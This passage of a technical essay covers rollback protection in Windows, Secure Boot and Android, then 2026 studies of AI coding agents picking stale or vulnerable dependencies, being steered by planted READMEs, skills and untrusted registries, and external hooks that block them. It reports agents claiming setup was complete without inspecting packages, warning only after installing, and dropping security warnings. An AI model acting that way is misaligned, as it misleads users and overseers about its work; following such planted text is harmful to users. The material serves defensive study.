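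Later that month, SafeBreach reported that an administrator could still take over the update process. Leviev had used this takeover to restore an old flaw that lets unsigned drivers into the kernel. Microsoft had left the takeover unpatched because it does not treat the step from administrator to kernel as a security boundary. Landau, the Elastic researcher who first reported the driver flaw, quotes Microsoft's explanation that administrators belong to the "Trusted Computing Base", the part of a system that everything else relies on. He finds this hard to reconcile with Microsoft's efforts to defend the same boundary with driver signing, Secure Boot and a list of blocked drivers.

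Microsoft is right that an ordinary program can't hold out against someone who is able to replace it. That is a reason to keep the minimum version where administrators can't write to it, and Microsoft's later fixes move in that direction. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024), which it revised until December 2025, describes three measures:

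- A policy that is on by default blocks outdated VBS files each time Windows starts. Uninstalling the update removes it.
- An optional policy does the same but also leaves a lock in the firmware. If someone removes the policy or substitutes an older one, the machine won't start.
- On some newer systems, the keys to VBS-protected data unlock only if the matching version of the default policy is in force. An attacker who rolls back both the policy and the files gets a working machine but can't read the data.

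A machine that fails the optional policy's check shows no error message and may restart repeatedly. Reformatting the disk doesn't remove the lock, and recovery drives stop working until someone updates them. Microsoft also had to replace the published installation commands in December 2025 after finding that they "did not work correctly". The key-based measure is less strict and lets a user go back by one update without losing access to the data, provided that the optional policy is not in use.

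Microsoft has been just as cautious about BlackLotus. It released the first optional fix in May 2023. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), last revised in June 2026, still gives no date for making the revocation compulsory and promises at least six months' notice.

### Revocation in Secure Boot

The DBX is a list of hashes and certificates in the firmware's storage. Changing it requires a signed update, and Microsoft issues only updates that add entries, so an administrator can't remove entries by replaying an old signed update.

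The main weakness of the DBX revocation list is its small size, which the BootHole revocations exposed. A comment in *sbat.h*, a source file of the network boot program iPXE, estimates that the list has room for fewer than ten revocation events across all signed software. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) reports that the list could not hold all the flawed Windows boot loaders. The guide published eight hashes but advised against relying on them, since the malware's developers could quickly switch to another old boot loader.

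In April 2024, Microsoft offered an option to block the 2011 certificate that had signed all earlier Windows boot managers, rather than continue listing individual files. This takes only one entry, but it also stops old installation disks and recovery drives from starting. Before applying the block, an administrator has to install a 2023 certificate and a boot manager signed with it. Microsoft warns that some firmware fails to accept the changes and that certain virtual machines running on VMware would no longer start. Microsoft's *IT admin guide* (2026) says that Windows Update is delivering the 2023 certificates automatically to consumer PCs because the old ones expire in 2026. Adding the new certificate doesn't revoke the old one, so a machine with both can still accept a boot manager from 2021.

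Replacing a certificate is too disruptive to repeat for every flaw, so Microsoft uses a Secure Version Number for later ones. The firmware stores a minimum number, and the boot manager refuses to run if its own number is lower. Boot managers from before this change don't make this check, so the certificate that signed them must also be revoked.

Linux systems use the generation numbers described earlier. They store the minimum generation number in a firmware variable that each update overwrites, so raising it takes no extra space. To stop someone from restoring an old, lower minimum, shim's design has the firmware reject any signed value whose timestamp is not later than the stored value's.

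Raising the minimum can also block software that people still use. Microsoft's *August 13, 2024—KB5041585 (OS Builds 22621.4037 and 22631.4037)* (2024) warns that a Windows update that raised the Linux minimum could stop Linux from starting on PCs that had both systems. The update was supposed to skip such machines, but it left some owners unable to start Linux. Microsoft later resolved the problem, according to heise online's *Microsoft solves dual-boot problems with Windows and Linux*.

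Someone with access to the firmware menu can still turn Secure Boot off and reset its lists. On a physical PC, this usually requires a person at the keyboard. On a virtual machine, whoever controls the host has the same access, and that could include an agent that manages cloud servers.

### Rollback indexes in Android

Android's *Use Verified Boot* explains why a phone needs a minimum version even if its update process is completely secure. An attacker may find a kernel flaw that gives them control only until the next restart, but they could use that time to install an older version of Android whose flaws allow a permanent takeover. The phone therefore records the most recent version it has run and will not start an older one.

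The Android Verified Boot documentation calls this number a rollback index. Manufacturers put one in the signed data for each system image and raise it when they fix security flaws. A device can have several indexes for different parts of the system, and the boot loader accepts an image only if every index is at least as high as its stored value.

Many phones hold two copies of the system so they can return to the old one if an update fails. Suppose copy A has the indexes 42 and 101, copy B is an update with 43 and 103, and the phone has stored 42 and 101.

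1. The phone installs copy B and restarts into it. Both indexes are high enough, so it starts, but the boot loader leaves the stored numbers alone.
2. If copy B doesn't work, the phone can go back to copy A, which still passes.
3. If copy B works, the phone marks it as successful. At the next restart, the boot loader raises the stored numbers to 43 and 103.
4. Copy A now fails the check, because 42 is lower than 43.

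The delay in step 3 lets the phone return to the previous release if the new one won't start. If a fault appears a week later, the only fix is a repaired release with indexes at least as high as the faulty one's.

The boot loader raises the stored numbers before it hands control to Android. It keeps them in tamper-evident storage, where it can detect any change made from inside Android. Android's *Device Integrity* requires manufacturers to include both the rollback check and this storage. Manufacturers still have to raise the index themselves. If a manufacturer never sets one, it stays at 0, and every old release with a valid signature passes the check.

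An owner who wants to run an older system can unlock the phone. The boot loader must first get physical confirmation, usually a button press. It then erases the user's data and sets the stored indexes to zero. Forcing a downgrade this way would therefore erase the data that a thief or malware was targeting. While the phone stays unlocked, it shows a warning for at least ten seconds every time it starts.

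### Counters in hardware

Some devices keep the minimum version in a chip, where restoring an old disk image doesn't affect it. The simplest method uses fuses, bits that the chip can change from 0 to 1 but never back. If the boot loader blows one fuse for each increase, the number of blown fuses is the minimum version. Nobody can lower it, including the manufacturer, so a mistaken increase is permanent. A chip with 32 fuses for this purpose allows 32 increases in the device's lifetime.

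Other chips store an ordinary number but accept only a command to increase it. A third method keeps the number in protected flash memory that accepts changes only from software holding a secret key. That software must be out of the main operating system's reach. U-Boot is a boot loader for small devices. Its documentation page *Android Verified Boot 2.0* lists OP-TEE, a secure operating system that runs beside the main one, as an optional part of U-Boot's Android support.

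Most modern PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a secure chip that records which software ran during startup but doesn't block any of it. NSA points out that a TPM could detect BlackLotus but not stop it. A company can still act on the record by having its network refuse machines whose startup measurements have changed. Similarly, Microsoft's attestation service, which checks these records remotely, reports a machine as healthy only if its rollback policy is at least a certain version. Complete control of the machine doesn't give the attacker control of the server that stores this minimum and makes the decision.

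### Why the security version is a separate number

Because a raised minimum is so hard to undo, all these systems except the DBX, which lists individual files and certificates, can use a number that rises only for security fixes. Suppose libfoo's developers gave their releases such a number and then published a faulty 1.6:

| Release | Change | Security version |
|---|---|---|
| libfoo 1.4 | Has the known flaw | 1 |
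| libfoo 1.5 | Fixes the flaw | 2 |
| libfoo 1.6 | New features, but crashes on some machines | 2 |

With a minimum security version of 2, a team can go back from 1.6 to 1.5 but not to 1.4. If the minimum followed the release version, installing 1.6 would have raised it to 1.6 and left the team with a program that crashes. A separate security version number also rises less often, which matters if each increase uses up a fuse or makes people replace their recovery drives.

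*SBAT security generations for the Linux kernel* (jsetje, 2023) explains that a generation number is a milestone showing that a program has fixes for specific problems, not a score for how secure it is. A release with security version 2 may have flaws that nobody has found. It can also fall behind when its developers stop looking for flaws. Shim's documentation recommends raising the minimum above the last number of any product whose support has ended, so that the product can no longer start.

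### Who can write to the minimum

| Stored minimum | Who raises it | How someone can get round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBX | Microsoft, with signed additions | Turn off Secure Boot in the firmware | Little space; old recovery drives stop working |
| Linux generation number | Signed update to the firmware variable | Turn off Secure Boot in the firmware | Older Linux systems may not start |
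| Android rollback index | Boot loader, after a successful start | Unlock the phone by hand and lose its data | No return to a release with a lower index |
| Fuse counter | Boot loader | Replace the chip or break the boot loader | Few increases, all permanent |

A minimum version protects a machine only if the party it restrains cannot change that minimum. That party must also be unable to alter the program that compares versions, as Leviev showed by altering the updater, or to control what happens when the comparison fails. The VBS lock, for example, protected its settings but did not keep VBS running.

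An agent that can edit a project can also change a version floor set in a project file, such as a minimum of 1.5 for libfoo. Moving the floor to a file that only administrators can change doesn't help if the agent runs as an administrator, as it often does inside a container. The floor has to be somewhere the agent has no account, such as a server that inspects each finished build and refuses to deploy one containing libfoo 1.4. The agent can still install 1.4 in its own container, but the flawed release doesn't reach the company's users. The floor also stays in place after the container is deleted. Someone other than the agent must be able to lower it, because a team will occasionally have a good reason to return to an older version. Android's button press is a useful model for that permission, since a program running on the phone cannot press the button.

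## How AI agents choose versions and sources

A version floor that agents can't lower is only useful if they would otherwise install old releases. Several studies from 2026 show that they do, often without an attacker. A language model learns version numbers from training data with a fixed cutoff date, and it can specify one without checking the registry for a newer release. Agents also follow text written by others, such as a project's setup instructions, so anyone who can edit that text can influence which versions and registries an agent uses.

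### Versions from training data

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured which library versions models choose with no guidance. The researchers gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. One set of prompts told the model to write a version number beside each library it imported. The other told it to supply a `requirements.txt` file, where it could omit versions. The researchers then looked up every library and version in a public database of security flaws.

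When the models wrote versions beside the imports, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks, depending on the model, included at least one known-vulnerable version. Most of those versions had a flaw rated high or critical. When the models wrote a `requirements.txt` file, the share of tasks fell to between 21.8% and 44.3%, probably in part because most models stated fewer versions. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries beside the imports but only 6% in `requirements.txt` files. Where a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the newest release, which an installer would normally pick.

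Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of these flaws were public before its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, so the model could have learned about them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had seen the relevant warnings but could not connect a specific version number with its flaws while writing code.

The percentages would probably be lower for a typical project, because the researchers used only libraries with at least one recorded flaw and marked a whole task as vulnerable if it included a single vulnerable library. Some of the flagged versions may have come from the researchers, who filled in versions that the models left out. The most common was release 6.0.1 of Django, a web framework, probably because it was the newest release when they did this. The models also answered in a single reply, without tools, so the results show what models have learned. An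 agent that can query a registry may do better.

### Different models, the same old releases

Models from different companies tended to choose the same releases. Requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, has more than 50 published versions, but 75% of the version numbers the ten models wrote for it were 2.31.0, which has known flaws. For another library, Django REST framework, 73% were 3.14.0.

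These releases were also old. Wang and colleagues found that the median release date of the versions each model chose was 9 to 31 months before that model's knowledge cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B, the model with the most recent training data, had the longest gap. Its cutoff was January 2026, but the median release date of its chosen versions was June 2023.

They suggest that a release popular for years appears in far more tutorials and manifests than one from last month, so models are trained on its version number much more often. They did not check this against any training data. If they are right, newer training data will help less than expected, because each new release starts out rare.

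An attacker's work is easier when AI models choose the same package versions. An attacker who knows that many AI-written projects use the same release of Requests can study that release and look for projects that expose its flaws. The attacker in the 2008 study lacked this advantage because they could not predict what a client would request. Asking a second model to review the first one's choices may not help, since it has probably learned the same version numbers.

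Replacing a vulnerable version can also take real work. For 95% of the vulnerable choices, every release within the same major version had a known flaw, so a developer would have to move to a new major version, which may work differently. Most of the libraries had at least one release with no known flaws in the database.

Around 11% of the versions that models wrote beside imports did not exist on PyPI. Several models specified version 4.8.0 of a computer vision package whose releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74. Other versions existed but were too old to install on the Python release the researchers used. Both mistakes stop the installer with an error, so they are less dangerous than choosing a vulnerable release such as Requests 2.31.0, which installs without any sign of trouble.

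### Agents that can query a registry

Sharma and colleagues tested agents that could run package managers and look up versions. They wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six package systems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning a dependency. Claude Opus 5.5, in the Claude Code harness, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in the OpenCode harness, each attempted every task three times.

The researchers called a version stale if the agent's declaration ruled out the latest release as of 2 October 2026. They excluded runs in which the agent never declared the expected package, which left 146 runs for Opus and 139 for DeepSeek. The table shows how many of these runs declared a stale version when nothing checked the agents' choices.

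| Package system | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| All except GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |

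GitHub Actions accounts for most of the stale runs. It has no install command, so both agents typed a version without looking it up. For example, they wrote `v4` for a common step that downloads a project's code, when they could have found the latest release, 7.0.1, with one query. These projects may still receive some fixes, because the `v4` label normally moves to the newest 4.x release.

On the other systems, the results depended largely on whether the agent looked up versions in the registry. Opus checked Maven's central registry in 24 of its 30 Java runs, and DeepSeek in only 14. With Python, agents mostly used a command that fetches the latest release or declared an open range, and none of the 44 runs produced a stale version. The Stack Overflow questions also concerned Python, but over a third of those tasks included a vulnerable version. The two studies used different models and packages,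 so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that agents choose much better versions when they get them from the registry.

An agent that looks up the latest version can still choose an older one. DeepSeek twice queried a search service whose index was out of date and accepted an old release of Spring Boot, a Java framework, as the newest. A freeze attack would have looked the same to the agent. In another run, DeepSeek saw that the latest release of a MySQL database connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

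Some old versions were sensible choices. Both agents picked an older release of a Go package because later ones needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. For a project that had to run on Java 7, both usually chose a release of the Kotlin language that still supported it. A count of stale versions includes these cases along with the careless ones.

The count can also miss old installs, because Sharma and colleagues treated a range such as `libfoo>=1.4` as current even though an existing lockfile could still keep the project on 1.4.

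### Changes to real projects

*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by five coding agents and 6,618 written by people, across 2,807 fairly popular GitHub projects. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Together, the pull requests contained 117,062 additions, updates and removals of dependencies. The researchers counted a version as vulnerable only if its flaw was already public when the author opened the pull request.

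| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions introduced | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Known-vulnerable versions removed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Removed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose a known-vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as people did. Their vulnerable choices were also harder to fix, because the nearest safe release was in a new major version for 36.8% of them, compared with 12.9% of people's. A fixed release existed for more than 80% of the vulnerable choices in both groups. However, the flaws people introduced were more severe on average. 23% of them were critical, compared with 12% for agents.

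Agents look much worse than people in the bottom row of the table, mostly because people removed 1,149 more vulnerable versions than agents did. Agents also introduced 265 more than people. The number of removals depends heavily on the task. A person assigned to upgrade old libraries will remove more vulnerable versions than an agent asked to add a button. Singla and colleagues warn that the two groups may have had different tasks, and they use the human figures only as context. The larger human pull requests were also much bigger than the larger agent ones.

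The rates of 2.46% and 1.64% are better evidence of how agents choose versions because they cover only changes in which the author had a version to choose. Differences in projects and tasks could still explain some of the gap. The agents studied also date from before 2026, and later ones may look up versions more often.

### Why the measured rates differ

The studies with no attacker report rates between about 2% and 56%, but they counted different things.

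| What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Coding questions whose answers included a known-vulnerable version | 36.7–55.7% |
| Agent runs that declared a stale version | 29% and 39% |
| Agents' added or updated dependencies with a known-vulnerable version | 2.46% |

Counting tasks with at least one vulnerable library version gives a higher rate than counting vulnerable dependencies individually, even when the agent's behaviour is the same. If each library in an answer independently has a 10% chance of being vulnerable, an answer with three libraries has a 1 − 0.9³ chance of including at least one vulnerable version, or about 27%. The choice of libraries also affects the rate, and the Stack Overflow study left out every library with no recorded flaw.

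A stale version is not necessarily vulnerable. If libfoo 1.6 added features but no security fixes, libfoo 1.5 would be stale but have no known flaw. The newest release can also be vulnerable if someone has published a flaw that the developers haven't fixed yet. Calculating vulnerability rates from the stale rates therefore requires checking each version.

Attackers also cannot exploit every known-vulnerable version. Skills are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, that teach an agent to do a particular job. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry. Among the skills whose dependencies they could resolve, 49.6% relied on a known-vulnerable version, and 78.3% of those had done so since publication. But text supplied by the agent could reach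 the flawed part of the library in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

That last figure covers an attacker who plants text for the agent to read, so it doesn't rule out other ways of reaching a flaw. But it suggests that counts of vulnerable versions greatly overstate how many programs someone could break into through an agent. The 49.6% is also uncertain because the scanner chose a version itself when a skill's author had given only a package name or an open range, so some of the versions it flagged weren't ones the author had specified.

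### Project files that mislead an agent

Most of the failures described so far come from what models have learned, but agents can also follow misleading text in a project's own files. In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested this in twelve scenarios with nine combinations of harness and model. The attacker in each scenario could edit the project's files, such as its README (the introductory instructions), but had no access to the developer's machine or to PyPI. The user asked the agent to set up the project and did not mention security.

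The researchers counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything. The table shows total results across the nine combinations for ten of the scenarios.

| Problem in the project's files | Caught before installing |
|---|---|
| Misspelled or confusingly similar package name | 989 of 1,080 |
| Extra registry that the project needs for a private package | 55 of 90 |
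| Other untrusted registries | 72 of 270 |
| Build script that changes the installer's settings | 30 of 90 |
| Known-vulnerable pin | 0 of 270 |
| Error message that recommends an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

Agents recognised nearly all obvious misspellings. They had more trouble with plausible variants, such as a name without its hyphen. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, installed those in 28 of 30 runs. When a file listed 377 misspelled packages, the most in any scenario, the agents caught the problem in only 44 of 90 runs.

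Agents usually accepted untrusted registries. Companies often run their own registries, so an unfamiliar address in a setup file is weak evidence of an attack. Bagmar and Saraf hypothesize that models have seen many security warnings about misspelled names but have seen extra registries mostly in legitimate instructions.

Results varied widely between agents, which the totals don't show. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every attack that used an untrusted registry, although the same model caught fewer of them in another harness. Before refusing an install, it had downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected the machine's secrets. In one of its failed runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that setup was complete and mentioned that the package had come from a local registry, but it had not inspected the package's contents.

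Reading the suspicious file did not always help. Claude Haiku 4.5 often quoted the settings that redirected the installer and then described them as ordinary company infrastructure.

The agents were much less likely to follow instructions in error messages. When the program stopped and told the user to install a package that neither the manifest nor the README mentioned, every agent declined in every run. The same agents accepted similar directions in a setup file, so an attacker gains a lot by getting a change into such a file. Reviewers may approve that change with little scrutiny if it appears to affect only documentation.

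Bagmar and Saraf did not test people on the same projects, so their results can't show that agents are easier to fool than people, who also install packages without checking them.

### Known-vulnerable pins and late warnings

The researchers pinned ten widely used Python packages to versions with published flaws and ran each case three times with each of the nine combinations. The agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs. The researchers had chosen versions that work on recent releases of Python, so that installation errors would not push an agent towards an upgrade. The models could describe the flaws when asked about them directly.

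Only Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a flaw during setup, and it did so after installing the package. This happened in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and in 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI, GitHub's harness. Bagmar and Saraf call this behaviour "install-then-flag" and count it as a failure. Agents also did this often when package names were misleading, correcting or reporting the mistake afterwards in 68 of the 91 runs in which they tried to install the wrong package.

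A late warning is more useful for some packages than for others. A malicious package can run its code during installation, so the warning may come after the code has stolen data. A library with an accidental flaw does no harm until a program uses it. That delay leaves time to upgrade, but it helps only if a person reads the warning and acts on it.

A second experiment tested whether agents pass on security warnings. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each installed 20 vulnerable pinned versions with pip, 20 with npm and 20 with Cargo. Pip and Cargo printed no security warnings, and neither model mentioned a flaw. npm checks for known flaws and prints a warning after installing the packages. Opus passed on that warning in all 20 cases, but GPT-5.5 did so in only one. An agent could similarly fail to report an error about expired metadata.

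The agents had reason not to change the versions silently, since the user had asked them to install the project's listed dependencies and other versions might have broken the program. The best response would have been to stop and ask the user, but none of the agents did.

Many projects already have such a pin, so an attacker doesn't have to plant one. Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub for exact pins to recent vulnerable releases of 20 Python packages and found matches in roughly 155,000 repositories, including copies of the same project. An agent that sets up one of these projects in the way the study describes will probably install the old version without saying so.

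### Steering through skills and vendors' documentation

A misleading README affects one project, whereas a skill can influence every task for which the agent loads it. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered skills so that a model would recommend an attacker's chosen package during ordinary programming work. With one model, the package appeared in every answer to one set of test questions. Across the other models and question sets, the rate was at least 21%.

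The researchers tested only small, older open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also measured only whether the package appeared in the model's answer, so the results do not show how often a current agent would install it. They did not test old versions of genuine packages, though a skill can recommend a version as easily as a name.

Newer products also follow harmful skills. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini CLI acted on malicious commands hidden in skills in about 96% of runs, and Alibaba's Qwen Code did so in more than 70%. The commands covered many kinds of attack, so these figures do not measure how agents choose packages.

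*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case outside the laboratory. Some companies publish text files that help AI agents use their websites and software. Researchers at an Israeli startup found 8,265 such files, of which 120 named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that reported back when a machine ran them.

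Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company responded, and a few dozen more responses followed. Records of which programs had started the installs showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved. Nobody had written the files to deceive an agent. The case shows that agents inside companies do install packages based on a vendor's documentation, but the failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing.

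### How these choices match a rollback attack

A successful rollback attack leaves a machine with an old, flawed release that passed every signature and hash check. An agent can produce the same result in several ways.

- **From training data.** The agent writes `libfoo==1.4` because it has often seen that version, and up-to-date metadata still permits it.
- **From a planted pin.** An attacker writes `libfoo==1.4` in the manifest, or a skill tells the agent to use that version. The package manager receives the same request as before and cannot tell who wanted the old release.
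- **From another source.** The agent points the package manager at a registry that offers genuine copies of libfoo but stops at 1.4. The package manager then picks 1.4 as the newest release. If the system checks signatures on its package lists, the attacker needs an old signed list that the client will still accept, or the agent must also add the attacker's key.
- **From another name.** The agent installs a package with a similar name that contains a copy of libfoo 1.4's code. This package can carry a valid signature of its own, and a version floor for libfoo does not apply to a package with a different name.

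An attacker who controls a package's source or name can usually do more harm than a rollback would. In tests by Bagmar and Saraf, the untrusted registries served packages built to collect information from the machine.

An agent can install an old version without a network attack. An attacker can pin one by editing the manifest, which is a text file, or the agent may choose one from the model's training data with no attacker involved. A manifest can also combine old releases from different dates if the registry still offers them, even though signed snapshots prevent a mirror from doing so.

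If the project's maintainers accept the agent's change, its lockfile will also spread libfoo 1.4 to every colleague who installs from it.

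## Checks placed outside the model

A team can stop an agent from installing libfoo 1.4 by instructing the model to check versions, or by running a separate program that checks them regardless of the model's output. An instruction takes less work, and in some tests it worked very well.

### What a good instruction can do

Bagmar and Saraf asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to set up a project that pinned a vulnerable release of urllib3, a Python library for web requests. With no security instruction, the model refused in 2 of 10 runs. When they told it to check every pinned version for known flaws and not to install a vulnerable one without a warning, it refused in all 10 runs, named the flaw and asked how to proceed. The model could evidently recognise the problem and only needed an instruction to check for it.

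Models can also use context that a simple check ignores. In the error-message scenario, every agent rejected the recommended package because the project didn't declare it and already contained the code the package was supposed to provide. A program that checks only names, sources and versions finds nothing wrong, because the package is a real one on PyPI.

Without security instructions, the strongest agent in the study, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, caught the attack in ten of the eleven main scenarios in every run. It always missed the eleventh, a pin to a known-vulnerable version, which is the scenario most like a rollback.

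### Where instructions fail

An instruction may help only with the problem it names. Bagmar and Saraf gave three OpenAI models increasingly specific instructions about package names and sources. Detection of an untrusted registry hidden in `requirements.txt` rose from 0% to 93%. Detection of a vulnerable pinned version stayed at 0%, although one model's output described it as "quite old". Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the contrast is large.

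Wang and colleagues tested an instruction that did address the right problem, telling ten models to avoid versions with known flaws. They compared the results with those from two other prompts, one with no such instruction and one with a list of safe versions.

| Prompt | Libraries given a known-vulnerable version, by model |
|---|---|
| No safety instruction | 33–46% |
| Instruction to avoid versions with known flaws | 32–47% |
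| List of safe versions | 10–22% |

The instruction lowered the rate by about two percentage points at best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 38.6% to 46.6%. The same model refused ten times out of ten in the urllib3 test, probably because that test gave an agent one specific version to judge and let it look things up. The models in the other study had to produce version numbers from memory in a single reply, and the instruction couldn't give them information they didn't have.

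The list worked better because a program had already looked up the versions in a flaw database and on PyPI. Some vulnerable choices remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release free of known flaws, and because the models added libraries that weren't on the list. In a separate set of coding tasks, supplying versions also raised the share of Sonnet's answers that installed and passed an automated code check from under a quarter to about 90%.

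A list in a prompt is still advice, and other text the model reads can contradict it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) points out that a model can't tell from a stored message alone whether its claim of authority is genuine. The prompt-based defences tested in that study worked for only some models, and attackers could bypass them.

### The same model in a different harness

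Bagmar and Saraf also ran the same model in two harnesses, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, with identical project files that directed the agent to an untrusted registry.

| Model and registry | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, registry on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, registry on the public internet | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

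Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but neither harness was safer overall. The researchers attribute the first result to a pause before Claude Code runs a command, which gives the model time to act on its suspicions. They attribute the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's system prompt. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment changed the whole harness at once, so it can't confirm which feature caused either difference.

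A team that relies on a model's judgement therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and other companies can change either. Providers update models without changing their names, so test results from June may no longer apply in December. The model can even change during a task. In 3 of the 360 Opus 5.5 runs by Sharma and colleagues, a safeguard flagged the request as sensitive, and Claude Code switched to the older Opus 4.8 for the rest of the run. A program that compares version numbers, such as 1.4 and 1.5, gives the same answer whichever model is running.

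### How a hook corrects a version

Sharma and colleagues built a hook called YUL that stops agents from declaring old versions of dependencies. For example, it would stop an agent from writing `libfoo==1.4` in `requirements.txt` when the latest release is 1.5.

1. **Intercept.** The harness holds the write before it reaches the disk and passes the proposed text to the hook.
2. **Parse.** The hook extracts each package name and the versions that the declaration allows.
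3. **Look up.** The hook asks the registry for libfoo's latest release and gets the answer 1.5.
4. **Block.** The declaration rules out 1.5, so the hook tells the harness to cancel the write. The file on disk stays as it was.
5. **Explain.** The harness sends the hook's message to the model in place of the tool's normal output. The message gives the old version and its replacement.
6. **Retry.** The agent writes `libfoo==1.5`. The hook repeats its checks and lets the write through.

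YUL also blocks version ranges that exclude the latest release and packages that don't exist in the registry. For install commands, it checks any version the agent typed. It allows commands without a version, since they fetch the latest release.

The explanation in step 5 matters because an agent that meets an unexplained failure may try another route or assume the action succeeded. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, likewise requires the monitor to tell the agent about a refusal so that the agent doesn't continue as if the action had taken place.

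### Results from two hooks

Bagmar and Saraf wrote a hook of about 400 lines for Claude Code that checks `pip install` commands. It makes seven checks:

- whether a name is suspiciously close to that of a popular package
- whether the package exists on PyPI
- whether its first release is less than 30 days old
- whether the command uses an untrusted registry
- whether a requirements file contains a hidden registry address
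- whether the command replaces pip's configuration file
- whether a pinned version has a known flaw

The last check blocks a version with a flaw only if a fixed release exists, and it lists the lowest one. For libfoo 1.4, it would suggest 1.5. If there is no fixed release, the hook allows the version, because blocking it would leave the agent with no upgrade to make.

The hook caught ten of the eleven scenarios, missing only the one in which an error message recommended a package. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code also caught ten but missed a different one, so the two together would have caught all eleven. However, the researchers had built the hook to catch these scenarios and didn't test it against an attacker trying to get around it.

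The hook's name and source checks wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages, including `tomli`, whose name is one letter away from `toml`. That is a low rate for popular packages, but it doesn't show how often the hook would interrupt ordinary projects, which also use obscure packages and private registries.

YUL instead requires the latest release, even if an older one has no known flaw. A hook may be able to enforce this rule even if a different rule would be better. Sharma and colleagues repeated their 60 tasks with YUL on and counted how often an agent that tried to declare a stale version ended up on the latest release.

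| Agent | Runs with a stale attempt | Ended on the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 42 | 39 (93%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode | 54 | 52 (96%) |

YUL helped most where agents had done worst. It corrected 56 of the 58 stale runs with GitHub Actions and all 22 of DeepSeek's stale runs with Maven. These counts cover only the main package in each task, so they leave out other corrections. In one run, for example, DeepSeek accepted new versions of four packages.

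YUL also worked against a direct instruction to skip checks. The researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up in the registry. The agent complied, but YUL blocked the edit. This was a single demonstration, but it shows the main advantage of a check outside the model, which is that persuading the model doesn't disable the check.

The study measured versions and did not report whether the finished programs worked. In one of the three failures with Opus, the agent kept an older release for compatibility, which may have been the right choice. In the other two, it declared the package in a part of the manifest that YUL didn't read. Manifests that are programs are harder to check, because a hook can't reliably work out what they declare without running them.

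### When the agent distrusts the correction

DeepSeek caused the other two failures by rejecting the hook's suggestions. YUL had suggested releases newer than the model's training data, and DeepSeek treated the suggestions as possible prompt injection. Its reasoning in one run included "v7 doesn't exist. This could be a prompt injection attempt". Similar statements appeared in 9 of its 30 GitHub Actions runs and in 2 of its Maven runs. In some of these runs, DeepSeek checked the suggestion against the official source and then accepted it.

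Opus applied the same kind of suggestion without objection, possibly because the two harnesses present such messages differently. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and its system prompt instructs the model to treat hook feedback as if it came from the user. OpenCode returned YUL's message as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying its source, so DeepSeek received an unexplained instruction in a tool's output, which is just what an attack would look like.

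That suspicion is useful elsewhere, and led every agent to reject a package recommended by an error message. A harness can preserve it by clearly labelling genuine hook messages, but then only the user or an administrator should be able to add a hook or put their own text in its messages.

The block doesn't depend on what the model trusts. YUL checks every attempt, so it refuses the old version each time the agent requests it. The agent may then leave the task unfinished, which will annoy the user but is better than silently installing libfoo 1.4.

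### Anderson's three conditions

The idea of checking a program's actions from outside is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would share. Some users might write hostile programs, and the operating systems of the time couldn't withstand a deliberate attack. The study proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with what the user is allowed to do.

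He set three conditions for it:

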